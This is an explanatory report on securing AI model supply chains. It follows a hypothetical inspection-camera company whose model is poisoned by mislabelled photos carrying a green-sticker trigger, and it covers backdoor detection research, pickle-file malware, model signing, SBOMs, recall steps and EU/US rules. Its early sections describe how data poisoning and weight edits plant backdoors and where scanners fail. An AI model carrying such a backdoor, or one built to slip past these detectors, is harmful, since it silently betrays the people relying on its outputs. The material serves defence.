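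Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could also learn its trigger rule. The attack works only if ordinary training can learn the rule from the poisoned examples, and the defender could run the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's models followed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule, neither did better than guessing.

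The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and getting those is usually the difficult part. It also doesn't cover backdoors that a maker adds by editing the weights directly. The theory therefore offers the least hope when the maker is dishonest, and somewhat more when an honest maker has trained on poisoned data.

### How well backdoor detectors work

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful method.

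Detectors that scored well in the programme's tests did not always do as well on other models. In a language-model round, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and at worst a detector did about as well as guessing. A backdoor that works only some of the time may still be enough for an attacker targeting 10,000 cameras.

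Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that works without knowing the trigger in advance. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples, and then tests the fragments as possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that also accept images, such as the cameras' model.

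The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their detection method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal computations on harmless prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. It ranks 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious. The ranking scored 0.91 out of 1 for one backdoored model (a random order scored 0.31) but only 0.40 for another (random: 0.17). An engineer still has to read the highest-ranked prompts and decide whether anything is wrong.

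Scanners can also raise false alarms. In the first test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner flagged all three backdoored models and all five clean ones. The results in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) look better, because a language model acting as auditor and a set of simple weight measurements could each find the paper's own edits. But the researchers knew what kind of edit to look for, and the edited models were all variants of three base models.

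A clean result from any of these tools is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Testing also has to cover the file that ships, because some models become harmful only after quantization.

### Model files that run code

A harmful file may not need a trigger. Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malware in a model's files. Such malware can run as soon as a program loads the model. The best-known risk is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many developers have used to store weights. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding an object, and some can call functions by name, including functions that start other programs.

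Safetensors avoids this by storing no instructions. A short header gives the name, number type and dimensions of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers that the loader copies into memory. GGUF files also hold data rather than a program, although they can include a prompt template, and *Conjunctive Poisoning* showed how much an altered template can do. Neither format makes a model safe, because a loader can have bugs, a repository may contain separate Python scripts, and both formats can store backdoored weights.

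A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. If it checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, it misses any that are not listed. If it allows only functions known to be safe, it flags harmless models that use unusual ones. A damaged file can also get past a scanner that stops when it hits an error, because Python may run the harmful instruction before it reaches the damage.

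Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 95, misses 5 and flags 999 harmless files. Fewer than one in ten alarms is real, so users may start to ignore the alarms. The camera company can avoid most of this trouble by refusing pickle files.

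### Tying a scan to the file that ships

A scan checks a file for dangers known at the time of the scan, while a signature shows whether the file has changed since somebody signed it. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and helped develop OMS, recommends using both and cites the SolarWinds attack.

As with an SBOM, a signed attestation can tie a scan result to one hash. For the cameras it might look like this, with invented field names and values:

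```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weights.bin", "digest": { "sha256": "b6c3..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "lineview/model-tests/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "scanner": "example-scan 5.3",
    "scanner_rules": "2026-11-28",
    "scan_result": "no executable code found",
    "cracks_found": "194 of 200",
    "test_photos": "e4d7..."
  }
}
```

The date of the scanner's rules matters because a file that passed in November may fail in January, once the scanner's makers learn of a new trick. An outside laboratory's signature on the crack test is stronger evidence than the company's own, but neither shows how the model handles inputs that nobody tried.

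### When an intruder signs as the company

If an intruder steals a long-lived key and the company keeps no public log, the intruder can sign a malicious model and backdate it. The company then cannot tell from the signatures which releases are its own, so it has to identify them from its records before signing them again with a new key.

Keyless signing makes the clean-up easier because it records signatures in a public log. Suppose the log shows 14 signatures by the company's release workflow in May, but the company's records list only 13 releases. The extra entry contains the hash of the intruder's file, which the company can use to block the file on every camera.

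This comparison fails if the intruder got into the build system and altered a planned release. The log and the records then both show 13, and one of the 13 is bad. To find it, the company would have to repeat each build on a separate machine.

### What signing still contributes

Supporters of signing can still reasonably argue that it narrows an investigation when a model causes harm. Suppose a company's inspection cameras start passing cracked parts, and their files match the signed hashes. The company can then stop looking for a tampered download or a contractor who changed the files on the cameras, and concentrate on the training data, the build system and the few people who can approve a release. Without signatures, it would have to investigate everyone who handled the files.

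The records also make a recall possible, but somebody has to notice the harm first, because none of the records would have revealed the sabotage. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several layers of defence, along with careful data sourcing and monitoring.

### Recalling a poisoned model from the cameras

Suppose that in December 2026 a factory tells the company that a contractor tampered with 250 of the photographs it supplied. Each one shows a cracked part with a small green sticker beside it, and is labelled "good".

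The company first hashes its stored training set and gets c815..., which matches the hash in the SBOM for model 4.2, so it knows it is examining the photographs used to train that model. If each factory signed its own folder, the company can also use the signatures to confirm which factory supplied the 250 photographs and exclude the other three factories from the inquiry.

Next, it searches its SBOMs for c815... and finds model 4.2 and a version for gateways. The search misses model 4.1, which used an earlier edition of the dataset with a different hash. To discover that 60 of the 250 photographs were already in that edition, the company has to check the list of hashes for individual photographs. Sixty may be too few to create a backdoor, but the company has no good way to be sure, so it recalls 4.1 as well. Model 4.0 is the newest model without any of the 250 photographs.

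An SBOM lists what is in a release, not which cameras run it. For that, the company needs the update server's records:

| Cameras | Number | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, running 4.1 or 4.2 | 8,600 | Sends model 4.0 |
| Connected, still running 4.0 | 500 | Leaves the model in place and blocks 4.1 and 4.2 |
| At factories without a network | 900 | Phones the factories, then sends technicians with memory sticks |

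The company publishes a new signed list, with a higher release counter, that approves only model 4.0. The cameras that kept a spare model have 4.1, so most of them must download 4.0 again. Afterwards, the company uses remote attestation to confirm what each camera has loaded, because the server's records show only what it sent.

Model 4.0 misses the hairline cracks that 4.2 could detect, so the factories have to check for them by hand until a replacement is ready.

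To build the replacement, the company should fine-tune `open-base-3b` again without the 250 photographs. Training model 4.2 further on clean pictures would be quicker but riskier. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, and in the experiments, training on clean data weakened one backdoor but strengthened others.

The factories also have to find the parts that the affected cameras wrongly passed. If each inspection result includes the model version, the time and the part's serial number, a factory can identify the affected batches and look for green stickers in the saved photographs. If the cameras recorded only "good" or "bad", the factory may have to inspect everything they approved since model 4.1 came out.

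The recall would be much harder if the poison were in the base model's training data. The company could find every camera whose model descends from hash 77ae..., but it would first have to hear about the problem from the laboratory, and it would have no clean version to go back to.

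## Who requires signing and bills of materials, and who uses them?

Neither the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) nor its AI Act requires a company to sign a model or prove what data it used for training. Current US federal policy doesn't either. The two European laws do require related measures, including SBOMs, secure updates and descriptions of training data, which take effect on different dates.

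| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Makers of new general-purpose AI models publish a summary of their training data |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe incidents in connected products |
| 2 August 2027 | The training-data summary becomes due for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Documentation duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems |
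| 11 December 2027 | SBOMs, secure updates and the other main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Documentation duties for high-risk AI systems built into products |

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the camera company

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most connected devices sold in the EU, including the inspection cameras. The manufacturer has to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". CISA's voluntary baseline also covers the components of those dependencies. The act's SBOM rule doesn't mention models, so the camera company could list its image library and the program that runs the model, leave out `open-base-3b`, and argue that it had complied.

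The company has to show the SBOM to a national regulator that makes a reasoned request, but does not have to publish it, so customers may never see it. The European Commission told its expert group in June that SBOMs under the act serve only for handling vulnerabilities (*5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products*, 2026). A regulator is therefore unlikely to use one to ask where a model's training data came from.

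The act also requires manufacturers to protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes, and to distribute updates securely. It doesn't mention digital signatures, but the camera company would probably need them, or something very similar, to meet these duties. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules, and by June they had agreed on a common approach to cryptography and secure updates.

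The update rules require the company to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This is a reason not to build the model into the same container image as the code, since a factory that wanted only a fix to an image-processing library would also get a new model. The company also has to keep each security update available for at least ten years. This need not weaken its protection against rollback, because it can archive old files while removing them from the list that cameras accept.

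The laboratory that made the base model may have no duties as a manufacturer, because the European Union generally exempts makers of free open-source components who earn no money from them. A hub does not become a manufacturer merely by hosting such components. The camera company must exercise "due diligence" over the components it builds in, including free ones. Checking the laboratory's signature would be sensible evidence of due diligence, but the act lets the company choose the method.

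The company can assess its own product and declare on its own responsibility that it complies with the act, without an outside check. The act requires stricter assessment for certain products, including smart home security cameras, but factory inspection cameras are not among them.

### Reporting a stolen signing account

Suppose the camera company discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that an intruder has taken over its signing account and sent altered models to some cameras. The act treats this as a severe incident if it could harm the cameras' ability to protect important data or functions. The company then has to:

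1. send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, through a reporting platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA;
2. send a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday, with an initial assessment and the measures it has taken;
3. send a final report within a month of that notification.

The company also has to tell the affected factories. If attackers are instead exploiting a flaw in the cameras, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. A public signing log would help in either case if the company could use it to find out by Thursday which files the intruder had signed.

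The contractor who added green stickers to the training photographs is a harder case. Nobody broke into a camera, and altered weights aren't obviously malicious code, but someone deliberately made the cameras unreliable at their main function. The company could make a voluntary report. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, suggests considering one when the classification is uncertain. The Commission is also preparing guidance on how the act fits with the AI Act, and in June it was tentatively aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

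The reporting duty already covers the 10,000 cameras in the field. Addleshaw Goddard explains that products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the act's other duties unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but manufacturers must still report incidents in them, even after support has ended. They don't have to search their old products for problems. A company that never checks its signing log may therefore have less to report than one that does, which could discourage companies from checking.

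### What the AI Act wants in writing

The AI Act requires much more documentation than the Cyber Resilience Act, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A camera that only sorts metal parts is probably not high-risk, though a similar camera in a medical device might be.

For a high-risk system, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation on where the training data came from, how the provider selected and labelled it, and how the system performed in tests. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. These reports are similar to the signed test results that the camera company could attach to its model, but the annex doesn't require them to include the hash of the tested model. An auditor could therefore be unsure whether a compliant provider's reports describe the 6 GB model or the 2 GB one.

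Article 15 also requires providers to guard against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained models where appropriate, which a signature alone cannot do.

These duties were originally due in August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

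Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models, including free open ones, to summarise their training data. If `open-base-3b` counts as general-purpose, the laboratory has to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, but it does not have to release the data, publish a hash of it or let anyone rerun the training. The camera company can quote the summary in its own records and a regulator can question it, but it is still only the laboratory's own account of the data.

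### US policy since January 2026

US federal agencies used to be allowed to use certain software only if its producer had signed a form attesting that it followed secure development practices. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports that the White House budget office withdrew this requirement on 23 January 2026.

*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by the office's director (Vought, 2026), tells agencies to set their own rules according to risk. They still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the old form and write contracts that require an SBOM on request, but they don't have to do either.

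Some parts of the government are stricter. Since March 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application with a deficient one, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that contractors for the Golden Dome missile defence programme also need detailed bills of materials. The camera company would need an SBOM to get a medical version of its product approved, but it could sell the ordinary version to a federal warehouse without one unless the agency asked.

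### How voluntary lists become binding

The G7 list for AI and CISA's July 2026 baseline are both voluntary. CISA writes that its elements "do not create new requirements" and that the document does not bind the European Commission, although Commission staff contributed to it. A company that follows the baseline therefore cannot be sure that it is complying with EU law.

A customer can make either list binding by putting it in a contract. Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, describes a case much like the cameras: a manufacturer's AI inspection tool begins to miss defects after the vendor updates the model. Without records of the model, its data and its update history, the manufacturer may be unable to tell an ordinary decline in performance from an attack. The firm advises buyers to require a bill of materials for the AI system, notice of significant changes before they reach production, and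 a promise that the records are accurate. It also wants vendors to impose the same duties on their suppliers.

The last of these is the hardest to get. The camera company can promise a factory accurate records of its fine-tuning, but it downloaded `open-base-3b` for free and has no contract requiring the laboratory to provide records. It would have to limit its promise to its own work or choose a base model from a supplier willing to sign such a contract.

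### Makers who sign

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to offer this. Signed models carry a badge on their page. NVIDIA demonstrates verification with DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras, so at least some of the signed models are meant for edge devices.

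The badge shows that a signature exists. To check their own copy of the model, users have to download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate separately and run the OMS tool. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace both. A careful company would obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

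IBM also signs Granite models, but it calls the feature experimental and says it is partly meant to get user feedback. The instructions specify version 1.0.1 of the tool, but the command they include installs 1.1.1. Even an extra file in a user's copy of the model can make the signature check fail.

Hugging Face offers an older kind of signature. Publishers can sign each commit (a recorded change to a repository) with the program GPG, and the site marks it as verified. The commit contains the hashes of large files, so the signature indirectly covers the weights. But downloading only the weights doesn't check the signature, and anyone who relies on the mark is trusting Hugging Face to have checked it. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file beside the model.

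### Users who check

Neither NVIDIA's post nor IBM's instructions include a figure for how many users verify signed models, and a count of signed models would not provide one.

Surveys about ordinary software suggest that producing records is much more common than checking them. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) finds that the Cyber Resilience Act is speeding up adoption. *SBOMs in 2026* (Gellynck, 2026) gives some of the figures. Of 334 organisations, 78% had started work on SBOMs, and 43% said the act had significantly accelerated their investment. These figures are probably higher than they would be for the average company, since the act directly affected 80% of the respondents.

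Cloudsmith, which sells software for managing artifacts, separately surveyed engineering teams about their daily practice. *Cloudsmith survey finds SBOM gaps before cyber law* (Knowles, 2026) reports that only 25% of teams automatically generated and verified an SBOM at every build. Most of the others did it by hand, after an incident or when an auditor asked. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the 78% and 25% figures are only roughly comparable. Both surveys also concern SBOMs for software, and the figures for models could well be lower because the tools are newer.

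A few users who check can sometimes protect the rest. Suppose an intruder replaces a signed model on a hub, 200 people download it, and each has a 1% chance of verifying the signature. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If that person reports the failure, the hub can warn everyone else. But the person may assume that a stray file caused the failure, which can easily happen with a Granite model. And if the intruder sends the altered file only to the camera company, other users' checks won't detect it.

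Once the camera company builds verification into its firmware, all 10,000 cameras check every update without anyone in the factory typing a command. Adoption could therefore be much higher on managed devices than among people who download models from a hub and have to choose to verify them.

### Why adoption is slow, and the replies

The most common complaint about this kind of record-keeping is that it is burdensome. Vought calls the earlier US policy's methods "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The objection is weak for signing alone, because hashing the cameras' model takes seconds and the release script needs one more command. People have to spend more time watching the signing log, dealing with failed checks and tracing the history of every dataset. Automation helps with the first two tasks but can't recover a dataset's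 history if nobody recorded it.

Neither supporters nor critics offer much data on the benefit. Vought's memorandum gives no figures to show that the old policy failed, and CISA gives none for its claim that SBOMs significantly shorten the time an organisation needs to respond to a new flaw. That claim is plausible for a company with dozens of releases, but much less so for one that produces SBOMs for an auditor and never searches them.

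Companies also worry about trade secrets. The US Commerce Department proposed that importers of certain vehicle communication hardware, and makers of connected vehicles, file bills of materials every year. According to Morgan Lewis, it dropped this requirement after comments about how sensitive the information was. Companies now certify that they have investigated their supply chain, and keep the evidence in case the department asks for it. Foley & Lardner suggest similar compromises for AI contracts, such as placing records in escrow, having an outside reviewer read them, or showing the most sensitive parts to fewer people. These compromises work well for bills of materials and training records. Trade secrets are hardly a reason to leave a model unsigned, because the signature reveals file names and hashes but not how the company trained the model.

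Immature tools are a better excuse for now. Foley & Lardner describe the standards for AI bills of materials as still developing, whereas ordinary software has well-established formats. IBM's signing is experimental, and KServe had not publicly accepted the proposed model check by early December 2026. People also need help with the tools that exist. According to the European Commission, respondents to ENISA's survey mainly asked for guidance, and ENISA plans to publish a reference design and advice on choosing SBOM tools.

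A maker gains little by signing models if its customers never check the signatures, and customers can't insist on signatures if few makers provide them. A factory that buys several hundred cameras could use the size of its order to require them from its own supplier. The Cyber Resilience Act lets buyers set stricter requirements than its own, so the contract could state that the cameras must refuse any model without the supplier's signature. Before paying, the factory could test a camera with two models, a signed one with a single byte altered and one with no signature, and see whether either loads.
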